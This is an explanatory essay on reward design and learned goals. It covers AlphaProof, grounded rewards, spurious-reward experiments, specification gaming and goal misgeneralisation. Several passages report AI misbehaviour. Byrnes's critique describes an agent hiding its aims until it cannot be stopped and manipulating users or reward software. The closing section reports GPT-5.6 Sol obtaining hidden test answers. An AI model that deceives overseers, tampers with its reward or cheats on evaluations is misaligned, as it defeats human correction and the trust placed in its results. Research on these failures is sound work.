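*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes two substitutes for human raters that developers have turned to because human feedback is hard to scale. One is a model that assesses the quality of answers, which has the same trouble with the exercise for back pain. The other is a reward that a program can verify.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof gets its reward this way. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a language model coupled with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind the company's champion chess and Go programs. AlphaProof searches for a proof, Lean checks each attempt, and the proofs that pass are used for further training. Together with a program for geometry problems, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International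 Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal.

Lean determines whether a proof establishes a given statement from the axioms, without relying on any rater's opinion. It treats a proof that looks strange to mathematicians the same as a familiar one, whereas a reward model would probably give the strange proof a low score because the raters whose judgments trained it would have done so.

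People supplied nearly everything else. They wrote Lean, chose its axioms, defined its terms and provided the problems. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the training data were 80 million statements that a program had translated into formal language. A bad translation does little harm in training, because a proof of the wrong statement is still good practice, but it matters when someone wants an answer to the original question. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, and subtraction on them gives 2 − 3 = 0. The rule that a − b + b = a then fails when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side equals 3. Lean would correctly reject any proof of the rule, but someone who meant ordinary subtraction would not learn whether the rule holds there.

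People also decided to count an accepted proof as a success. They could have reversed the sign of the reward without changing which proofs Lean accepts.

It is odd to call Lean's verdict world-dependent, because the same proof of the same statement gets the same verdict whatever happens in the world. The reward model also computes a fixed result from a text, but it reproduces judgements that people have made. The people who wrote Lean's rules decided what counts as a proof, without knowing how those rules would apply to most of the statements AlphaProof worked on.

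Tests for computer programs are a looser version of the same thing. Suppose a model has to write a function that recognises leap years, and gets a reward if the function is right about 2023 and 2024. A function that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, even though it wrongly accepts 1900. Adding 1900 to the tests would make it fail. The reward therefore depends both on what the function returns when it runs and on which years the test writer chose.

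Some language models have improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random, so what a model learns may not all come from the checker.

### Judging a recipe and tasting the cake

In most areas of life, no program like Lean can verify that something works. A diet or a language course can't be checked from its description, but we can wait and measure what happens to the people who follow it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose making such measurements the main source of reward. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is the textbook's co-author.

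They divide the recent history of AI into an era of simulation, when agents mastered games with clear scores, and an era of human data, when language models learned from what people had written. They expect an era of experience to follow, in which agents act in the world for months or years and learn mainly from the results. An agent would receive one long stream of experience instead of short conversations that don't affect one another. It would act through software and machines as well as conversation, and plan by predicting the effects of its actions.

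Their proposal about rewards distinguishes *human prejudgement* from *grounded rewards*. A reward comes from prejudgement when an expert judges the agent's proposed action before seeing its consequences. Grounded rewards are "signals that arise from the environment itself". A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and level of activity, and a language tutor's could be the student's exam results. For an agent trying to slow global warming, the reward could be the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

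People can be the source of a grounded reward. Suppose an assistant suggests a cake recipe. Someone who bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward, while an expert who marks the recipe after only reading it is prejudging it. Both reports are opinions, and the two people may have the same taste in cakes, but only the taster's report depends on how the cake turned out. For example, if the recipe calls for a spoonful of vinegar, which helps some cakes to rise, an expert who dislikes the idea may mark it down, while a taster who doesn't know about the vinegar may like the cake. The taster's report will also get worse if the oven runs too hot, which has no effect on the expert's mark.

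Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits what agents can achieve, because an agent can't discover a better strategy if the raters fail to appreciate it. This seems right. AlphaZero learned new strategies in chess and Go from the results of games alone, and a rater with conventional tastes might have discouraged some of them. Silver and Sutton also say that agents trained on human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge, but this doesn't follow, because people can often recognise a good thing that they could not have made. A rater who has never written a joke can tell that a new one is funny. The limit is therefore what people can recognise, which in some fields is well above what they can produce and in others, such as medicine, may be well below what is possible.

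The taster's report also leaves a lot out. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes a judge who likes a cake's chocolate shavings, finds the ganache perfect and wants far more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". A reinforcement learning algorithm must then infer from hundreds or thousands of such scores what one sentence about cherries would have explained. The score is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, but it may contain less information about the cake than a thoughtful expert's comments on the recipe.

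Silver and Sutton's chapter is a manifesto and reports no new experiments. Its examples are mostly AlphaProof and games with clear rules for winning. It is still an open question whether rewards based on heart rates and exam results can train an assistant as effectively as rewards for winning trained AlphaZero. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with reported initial funding of about a billion dollars.

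### Who chooses the measurements

A heart-rate monitor passes the lamp test easily. If the user's heart slows down, the reading changes, and no designer has to decide that it should. But a reading is not yet a reward. Suppose a health assistant is choosing between two plans for a user, and that its reward is

r = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (extra sleep)

with heart rate in beats per minute and sleep in units of ten minutes a night. Running at dawn lowers the user's heart rate by 6 but costs half an hour of sleep. Walking in the evening lowers it by only 2 but adds twenty minutes of sleep.

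| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Reward if w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | Reward if w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn runs | 6 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| Evening walks | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

With equal weights the assistant learns to recommend walks, and with the other weights it learns to recommend runs, although the user's body and the monitor are the same in both cases. Someone also decided to measure sleep and heart rate rather than, for example, how much the user enjoys the mornings. They also decided to treat a lower heart rate as better, which is sensible for most people but not for someone whose heart is already too slow. More data from the monitor would not correct any of these decisions, just as the light-seeking robot would not learn from more time in the room that it should have been looking for the dark.

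Some of the signals Silver and Sutton list also contain other people's standards before any weighting. A language exam result depends on what the student has learned, but the examiners decided how much accent matters compared with grammar. Silver and Sutton also suggest that an agent looking for stronger materials could learn from a materials simulator. The simulator calculates strength from its programmers' equations, so its results reflect the real material only as far as those equations are right.

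Silver and Sutton recognize that someone has to choose what to measure. They propose that a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and its environment, because nobody could steer an agent that pursued one fixed measurement forever. If the user says "improve my fitness", the network might return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would gradually adjust how the network selects and combines the signals. For example, if a user complained that dawn runs were exhausting them, the weight on sleep would rise.

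They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements below it. As in the formula for r*, the agent learns from r and an outer process chooses r, but the outer process's score F is now the user's satisfaction. The user therefore provides F, which the researchers wrote themselves in Singh and colleagues' experiments. The developers still chose to maximise satisfaction, however, and trained the network that interprets users' requests.

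So these rewards are grounded in the sense that their values depend on the world, but people still supply the standard behind them. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's main claim, which is about how much agents could learn. An agent can find a treatment that no doctor would have thought of, even if a person told it to look for treatments. Most people also wouldn't want an assistant with its own standard, since it might prefer some other project to their fitness. The distinction matters only if someone takes "grounded" to mean that the agent's goals, or the meanings that depend on them, no longer come from people.

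The user's satisfaction also complicates the contrast between recipes and cakes. Somebody who eats a cake has experienced its taste but not yet its effect on their teeth. A user may be delighted with a health plan whose most important consequences will arrive in thirty years. Their report of how they feel this month is grounded, but their view of the later effects is a prejudgement. An assistant that learns over months would have to rely on such reports, or on measurements like heart rate that matter mostly because they predict something else. The textbook's warning about chess pieces applies to these measurements too, because a lower heart rate is usually a means to health rather than health itself.

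### Can users correct a reward that has gone wrong?

Silver and Sutton think that trial and error can deal with badly chosen rewards. Their example is the familiar agent that maximises paperclip production. If people showed signs of concern, the reward function could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system, and they admit that, as with people, there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

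Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a long criticism of this part of the chapter in 2025. He agrees that very powerful AI may well come from reinforcement learning agents like those Silver and Sutton describe. But he thinks Silver and Sutton have no workable plan for making such agents care about what their users want, and that an agent built as they outline would by default be indifferent to people and willing to deceive them.

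Byrnes starts from the gap between a measurement and what people care about. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker gets the same reward whether the user walks or something else shakes the tracker. Adding a reward for the user's reported satisfaction doesn't close the gap, because the agent can raise it by flattering or pressuring the user. Developers normally handle such problems by noticing bad behaviour and editing the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works for today's simpler agents, but he expects it to fail once an agent understands what the developers will do. A paperclip maximiser that predicts an edit to its reward will also predict fewer paperclips afterwards, so it has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it.

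The textbook's boundary between agent and environment assumes that the agent can't change its reward at will. The assumption is safe for a chess program, which can only move pieces. But an agent that acts for months through the same computers that people use might be able to get access to the software that computes its reward, or influence the person who adjusts it. An agent can also influence a grounded reward in more ways than it can influence a game score, because more events in the world affect the grounded reward.

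Silver and Sutton say that an agent could recognise when its behaviour causes concern or distress and change it accordingly, and that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow any rapid self-improvement. They concede that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene. The point about recognising distress doesn't answer Byrnes, because a skilled manipulator also recognises distress, and what the agent does about it depends on what its reward has trained it to seek.

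A better reply is that people learn partly from reward, yet many would refuse a drug that made them feel permanently successful while their projects failed. A captured revolutionary may choose to die under torture rather than reveal a secret, although talking would end the pain at once. Human brains are physical systems, so some combination of innate drives and learning must produce agents that care about more than their own reward signal, at least some of the time.

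This is a good reason to think the problem has a solution, and Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks much of people's kindness comes from innate social drives, and that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function with the same effect. Evolution found those drives by something like the search for r*, over a very large number of lives. To repeat the search, developers would need a fitness function that scores kind agents higher than agents that only seem kind, even though they would be judging both from the outside.

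## What is fixed before feedback arrives: sensors, learning rules and pretraining

Singh and colleagues varied the reward function but kept the agent's senses and learning rule fixed. Any feedback signal acts on a system that already exists. It can strengthen a response in one situation and weaken it in another only if the system can tell the two situations apart.

Suppose the lamp in the robot's room now switches at random between red and green. The designer wants the robot to stay under a green lamp and leave a red one, so she gives it +1 for staying under green and −1 for staying under red. The robot's sensor reads 1 for both colours, so its table has only one entry for staying in the light, which receives +1 and −1 equally often. Counting only the immediate reward, the average is 0, and the robot can't learn anything about colour however long it stays in the room. With a colour sensor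 it would have two entries, which would settle at +1 and −1. Rewriting the reward function wouldn't help, because the reward already depends on colour.

The learning rule and whatever a language model has learned from text are also in place before the first reward arrives. People usually fix these in advance, but some researchers have tried to let feedback shape them too.

### Three classes of device

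Cariani (1998) divides robots and animals into sensors, effectors (the parts that act, such as wheels or muscles) and the coordination between them. He classifies devices by which of these can change in response to how well the device performs. In a fixed device, none can. An ordinary learning device keeps its sensors and effectors but changes which action follows each sensor reading, as the light-seeking robot does. The rarest devices can also alter their sensors or effectors, or build new ones.

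Cariani's dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), called these classes nonadaptive, computationally adaptive and semantically adaptive. He chose the word "semantically" because he thinks sensors determine what a device's internal states refer to in the world. Replacing the robot's light sensor with a microphone, for example, would change what a reading of 1 refers to.

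Bird, Layzell and colleagues, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, compare a device's basic readings and actions to the letters of an alphabet. Ordinary learning combines existing letters into new words, while building a sensor adds a letter. Their example is the Khepera, a small research robot whose sixteen sensors can each register 1,024 values. It has 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations of readings, far more than it could ever use, but none of them would indicate that someone had whistled.

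Cariani says that a device has a degree of *epistemic autonomy* from its designer when it can choose the nature of its own inputs. The designer no longer has to foresee which features of the world the task will require. This matters because computation cannot make up for information that the sensors leave out.

A new sensor can also help when the existing sensors provide the needed information in a form that is hard to use. Suppose a fruit is edible if it is red or soft but not both. A simple classifier that adds points for redness to points for softness, and accepts any fruit above some total, can't learn this rule. If redness alone is enough to pass the total, and so is softness alone, a fruit with both scores even higher and is wrongly accepted. A sensor that detected the edible fruit's smell would make the task easy.

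Devices can sometimes make new distinctions without new sensors. For example, a robot that can't tell a full box from an empty one by looking could push both and see which moves further. Cariani calls this active measurement. He also includes under this term the use of instruments such as Geiger counters, which turn radiation people can't sense into clicks they can hear.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

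In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated devices that grew their own sensors. According to Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Pask put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of electric current. Threads of iron formed where the most current flowed. Because iron conducts better than the solution, later current tended to follow the same threads. Threads that carried no current dissolved.

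Some electrodes controlled an output that a person could observe. When the output was what the person wanted, the device received more current, which allowed more threads to grow. The reward did not specify the threads' shape. Vibration, temperature, magnetism and the chemistry of the solution all affected the threads' growth, so any of these could become an input if it influenced how much current the device received.

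After about half a day of training, one of the devices Pask grew could distinguish a 50 hertz tone from a 100 hertz one. He also grew devices that detected magnetism and differences in acidity. Cariani wrote in 1998 that these were apparently the only artefacts so far that had found for themselves, in an extremely limited way, which features of the world were relevant to a task.

The experimenter still chose the dish, solution and electrodes for Pask's ear, and decided to reward it with extra current for distinguishing two tones. Rewarding responses to magnets instead could have produced a magnet detector from the same materials. The ear therefore had some epistemic autonomy, but the experimenter set the standard it had to meet. Cariani's account allows for this because it treats a device's sensors separately from the mechanism that evaluates its performance.

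### The evolved radio

Paul Layzell found a similar case by accident. He wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. It had to run at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitor that normally sets the rate. His equipment connected ten transistors through a grid of electronic switches. A genetic algorithm set the switches, and a computer tested each design as a real circuit.

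Random networks of transistors rarely oscillate, so Layzell gave some fitness for any strong output signal, even noise. Signals above 60 hertz received more if they were steady and close to the target frequency. Steadiness was the lowest frequency in the sample divided by the highest. A signal that stayed between 24,000 and 25,000 hertz had a ratio of 0.96, while one that ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 had a ratio of 0.2.

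Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate steadily when Layzell examined them. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were stable enough during each two-millisecond test to pass for steady oscillation. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial, although nobody had designed them, or the open switch they led to, as parts of a radio.

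Layzell had chosen the components, the formula and the length of the test. He had also set the 60-hertz limit to keep out the hum of the British mains supply, which is at 50 hertz, but he had not foreseen the radio waves.

Bird and Layzell argue that this could not practically have happened in a simulation, because a programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment can affect a sensor and how. They think a device can build a new sensor only if it is in the physical world and its components have no fixed functions and respond to many kinds of influence. Layzell's attempt to simulate one of his successful oscillators supports their argument. He included all the stray electrical effects he expected in the real circuit, but the simulated version didn't oscillate. This shows how hard it is to anticipate what matters, though a programmer who had thought of radio waves could have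 included them in the simulation.

The radio was less clearly a sensor than Pask's ear was. The ear responded differently to different tones, while the radio circuit only needed a wave at its output, which the computers supplied. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate raised their output voltage when someone's hand came near. A device could have used this to detect people, but the fitness formula did not reward it, and evolution did not develop it further.

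Few engineers have followed this route. *Metasensor* (2024) reports that research on evolving robots' sensors often amounts to choosing a combination from the designer's library. One reason may be that combining ordinary readings is enough to detect many things. A network that receives a million pixels from a camera can learn to respond to edges, fur or faces without a dedicated sensor for any of them. Cariani suggested that groups of nerve cells could act as internal sensors in a similar way, so his boundary between new letters and new words is not sharp. But a camera that does not respond to infrared light still gives the network no information about it.

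### Why every learning rule has a bias

Good sensors don't determine what a system should do in situations it hasn't encountered. Suppose a robot sorts berries using three yes-or-no sensors, for red, large and soft. It has learned from feedback that a red, large, soft berry is good, and that a berry with none of these properties is bad. Now it finds a red berry that is small and hard.

One learning rule checks the sensors in order and uses the first property that fits all the examples. Redness fits both examples, so this rule classifies the new berry as good. Another rule copies the label of the most similar berry in memory. The new berry differs from the good berry in two properties and from the bad berry in only one, so this rule classifies it as bad. Both rules are right about every example so far, so the feedback gives no reason to prefer either.

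The sensors distinguish eight kinds of berry, which can be labelled good or bad in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The two examples are consistent with 2⁶ = 64 of these. The new berry is good in 32 of them and bad in the other 32, so the examples give no reason to prefer either label. Any rule that classifies the new berry must therefore rely on something besides the examples, which computer scientists call an *inductive bias*. Without one, a rule could classify only the kinds of berry in its examples.

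If the robot tries the new berry, it will find out whether that kind is good. But it will face the same problem with the next unfamiliar kind, and 20 yes-or-no sensors would distinguish more than a million kinds. Every system that generalises must get a bias from somewhere, including the unsupervised networks that Taddeo and Floridi objected to because a person had chosen their built-in biases.

Some biases suit the world better than others. If the poisonous berries can always be identified by their colour, a rule that checks redness first will make fewer mistakes. Someone could try many learning rules in many situations and keep the one that learns best. Feedback would then select the bias, but only from the rules included in the search and according to some measure of success.

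### A learning rule discovered by machine

In Q-learning, people decided that the agent should predict its long-run reward, and they wrote the formula that corrects the prediction. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced that formula with a neural network. The network receives a record of the agent's actions, its predictions and the rewards it received, and produces targets. The agent then changes its behaviour and predictions to match these targets more closely.

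People defined some of the agent's predictions in advance and left others without an assigned meaning, so the search could determine what was worth predicting. In the 2020 paper *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh had already used a method that searched for both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions.

The search runs on two levels. Many agents play games and learn by the current version of the rule. An outer process then adjusts the network that contains the rule, so that agents using it will earn more reward, and the agents go on learning with the revised rule. The search aims at

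u* = argmax E[G(u)], over all u in U

Here u is a learning rule, U is the set of rules the network could express, and G(u) is the total reward of an agent that learns by u. E is the average over games and agents. This formula is close to Singh and colleagues' formula for the best reward function, and Singh co-wrote both papers. In the earlier experiments the researchers fixed the learning rule and varied the reward function, and they did the reverse here.

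One version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. It averaged 13.86 across the games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. In a game where random play earns 100 points and a human earns 600, an agent with 7,030 points would score (7,030 − 100) / (600 − 100) = 13.86.

A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), reports that this rule beat earlier human-designed rules on the same games. Disco57 also worked on games that were not part of the search, including the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, which came from a more varied set of environments, did better still.

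Oh and colleagues found that some of the discovered predictions captured large rewards that were coming soon, and others captured how varied the agent's actions were about to become, though nobody had told the agents to predict these things. So the search used the results of play to learn part of what designers normally decide.

The researchers still supplied the outer objective, which was to earn as much reward as possible in these games. They also chose the games, the network's structure and the method for adjusting the network, which was itself a learning rule that people had designed. A third level could search for that method, but it would need its own objective and starting method. More varied environments produced a better rule, which suggests that the discovered bias depends heavily on which environments people include.

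### Mathematics scores that rose with random rewards

A language model has learned a great deal before it receives its first reward. This happens during *pretraining*, when the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining is also learning from feedback, since the text determines which word was right. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and in mathematics the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

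Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much this later feedback contributed. They used a common algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and the program compares their rewards:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive A makes the words in an answer more likely in future, and a negative A makes them less likely. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1, −1, −1 and +1. If coin tosses determine the rewards, each answer is as likely to be strengthened as weakened, so one would expect the model to learn nothing useful.

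The main subject was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had trained to do mathematics. It began with 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. These were its gains with different rewards:

| Reward | When an answer received 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matched the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matched the most common of 64 earlier answers by the same model | 27.1 |
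| Incorrect answer | It matched a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It put something inside the box for final answers | 13.8 |

Training gave similar gains, though at different speeds, when the coin's probability of giving a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5. When no answer was rewarded, nothing changed, as the formula predicts.

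Random and incorrect rewards did little for two other model families, OLMo and Llama, and sometimes lowered their scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also benefited much less from them on AIME 2025, a competition held after the developers had collected all these models' training text. Rewards other than the correct one changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

### Habits from pretraining

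Shao and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were correct in 60.9 percent of the solutions with code and 28.0 percent of those without. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions with code eventually rose to 95.6 percent.

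We can estimate how much this change of style contributed. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, the new mixture would give

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5 percent

That is about 10 points above the starting score, or nearly half of the 21.4-point gain. The estimate is rough because the problems the model first solved without code may have been harder.

A more direct test used no rewards and instead made every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also did worse with code than without it, and nearly all of its gains from training came on problems where it stopped using code. Whether using more code helped therefore depended on what the model had learned in pretraining.

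Code can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding incorrect answers still improved performance on MATH-500 when solutions with Python received no reward. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also reduced other unwanted behaviors, such as repetition. They add that many incorrect answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them could still strengthen mostly sound reasoning.

If most of the model's rewarded answers were correct, so were most of the penalised ones, so the coin tosses gave correct answers no advantage. Shao and colleagues propose that the tosses still strengthened the model's habits because of GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one round of training can raise a word's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Words the model already tends to write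 can therefore gain more probability. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer helped reliably, although some runs improved by chance. If their explanation is right, the preference for old habits came from the learning rule rather than the reward.

### Remembered test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gains on MATH-500 but explained them differently. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems during pretraining. Given only the first 60 percent of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent, respectively. On a test from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems.

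Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training text. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

This is good evidence that MATH-500 was a poor test for this model. But the new problems were long calculations with fractions and powers, and a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with those, so the result doesn't show that memory accounts for everything. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memory as the explanation, and proposes that these rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

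The measured gain also depends on the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format made the untrained model do much worse, so part of its apparent progress was adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims reinforcement learning has improved reasoning should at least beat a model that receives a few worked examples in its prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiments, adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent compared with the usual prompt, without any training, which is close to the gain from random rewards.

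### Later replications

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and argue that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They say clipping makes the model's answers more uniform, which may or may not improve them. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another reasoning model, so they doubt that remembered test questions fully explain the gains. But they cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

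*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. In a further experiment, it replaced the mathematics questions with strings of random words, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. So the prompt can bring out a useful behaviour, which a random reward then sometimes strengthens.

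*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026 and now state in its summary that large gains from random rewards can occur without "genuine capability improvements". In the first version, they were more tentative about the mechanism and left it for future work.

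### How much information the rewards carried

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information about whether an answer is right. A reward for correct answers carries almost exactly one bit when the model is right about half the time, and about 0.47 bits when it is right nine times out of ten, because the reward is then easier to predict. A reward assigned by coin toss carries none, however accurate the model is, so the 21.4-point gain came without the model getting any information about mathematics from the rewards.

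The 7.7-point difference between the results for correct rewards (29.1) and random rewards (21.4) understates how much the model learned from correct rewards. With correct rewards, the share of solutions with code rose at first and then fell, while the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This suggests that it was learning something it could not learn from random rewards. Correct rewards also led to better results on the newer competition and the generated arithmetic, and they were the only rewards that clearly helped the OLMo models. A rise in a test score is therefore a poor measure of how much a model learned from its rewards, unless researchers also train a copy with random rewards and compare the two.

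This problem is much smaller for a system that starts with little knowledge. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so its skill had to come from playing against itself and from the rules built into it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was probably pretrained on many solutions that used Python, as Shao and colleagues conjecture. The people who wrote those solutions influenced what its rewards could bring out, though they had no part in choosing the rewards.

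## When learners satisfy the signal but not the designer's intention

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher in mathematics after training on rewards that carried no information about mathematics. Other learners score very well on a signal that works exactly as its designer wrote it, but still don't do what the designer wanted. These cases are a problem for the view that trained systems inherit their meanings from their designers. If a simulated creature inherited its designer's concept of walking along with its fitness score, we would expect it to walk.

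### An argument against simple inheritance

The simplest version of the inheritance view is that a designer's concept passes into the learner through the feedback signal. The argument against it goes like this:

1. If the designer's concept passed into the learner through the signal, a learner that scored well would do what the designer meant.
2. Some learners score well and do something else.
3. So, at least in those cases, the concept did not pass through the signal. Only a measure did, which is a quantity that the designer expected to go along with the concept.

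For example, a teacher who wants pupils to understand the French Revolution might test them on dates. Pupils who memorise the dates get full marks, but they do not learn from the marks what the teacher means by understanding a revolution.

Plenty of evidence shows that learners can satisfy the signal without fulfilling the designer's intention. It is more doubtful that a learner with a concept of that intention would act on it. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole may know perfectly well what the law was for. Similarly, a language model trained on a great deal of text about cheating might have the concept and still not act on it, though this is hardly possible for a simulated creature with a very simple brain.

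### Two cases from simulated evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs, or for bodies that moved like snakes, but the creatures became tall and rigid and scored well by falling over.

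Toppling worked because it could score higher than crawling. As a rough example, suppose the computer tracks the centre of the creature's body. A tower 20 units tall moves its centre about ten units sideways when it topples, which averages one unit per second over a ten-second trial. A creature that crawls at half a unit per second scores half as much, and it needs joints that work together. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the computer began measuring.

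Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that could learn during their lives which objects were safe to eat. Each generation, the researchers randomly changed which objects were food and which were poison, so that evolution couldn't build in the answers. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what their senses detected. They could do this because the researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to eat every other object. That rule is right for all 20 objects in an alternating series, but for only about ten if the order is random. Randomising the order solved the problem.

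Sims's formula was a poor measure of walking, but the formula for eating gave credit for what the researchers wanted, which was eating food and avoiding poison. The loophole was in the order of the objects. In both experiments, as with Layzell's circuits that amplified radio waves, the learner used something the designer had overlooked.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that robust models of digital evolution "do not blindly reflect the desires and biases of their creators". They seem right about desires, but the networks very closely reflected their creators' habit of alternating food and poison.

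### One reward that fits two goals

A learner can also go wrong when the reward is exactly right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

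The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not have determined which of the two the agents learned, and they apparently learned whichever was easier.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to pursue a reward R′ that differs from the intended reward R. To distinguish such an agent from one that is simply lost, they compare how probable its path would be if it were seeking some goal with how probable the path would be if it were following an arbitrary set of rules. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location was about eight million times more probable if the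 agent was seeking a goal. When an agent had only memorised a route and began from a new place, its path was slightly more probable under the arbitrary rules. The method depends on which goals the researchers consider possible, and they admit that it is impractical for large environments.

The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were highest near the end of a level and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was present. The researchers also built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going and passed through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor had learned something like "go right" and the critic something like "reach the wall", although both had learned from the same coin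 reward.

Varying the training levels greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2 percent of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each level was enough to produce agents that went to it wherever it was. A later report, *CoinRun* (2023), claims that an agent using a different algorithm learned to seek the coin without any reward information from the new levels. If so, the preference for coins must have come from the algorithm, since the reward did not supply it.

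Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is the mistaken one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. The training rewards would have been the same whether the designers meant "find yellow things" or "find lines", so the agent's preference for colour came from its learning bias. Philosophers face a similar ambiguity when they ask what a mental state represents.

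### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In some runs, for example, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

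| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

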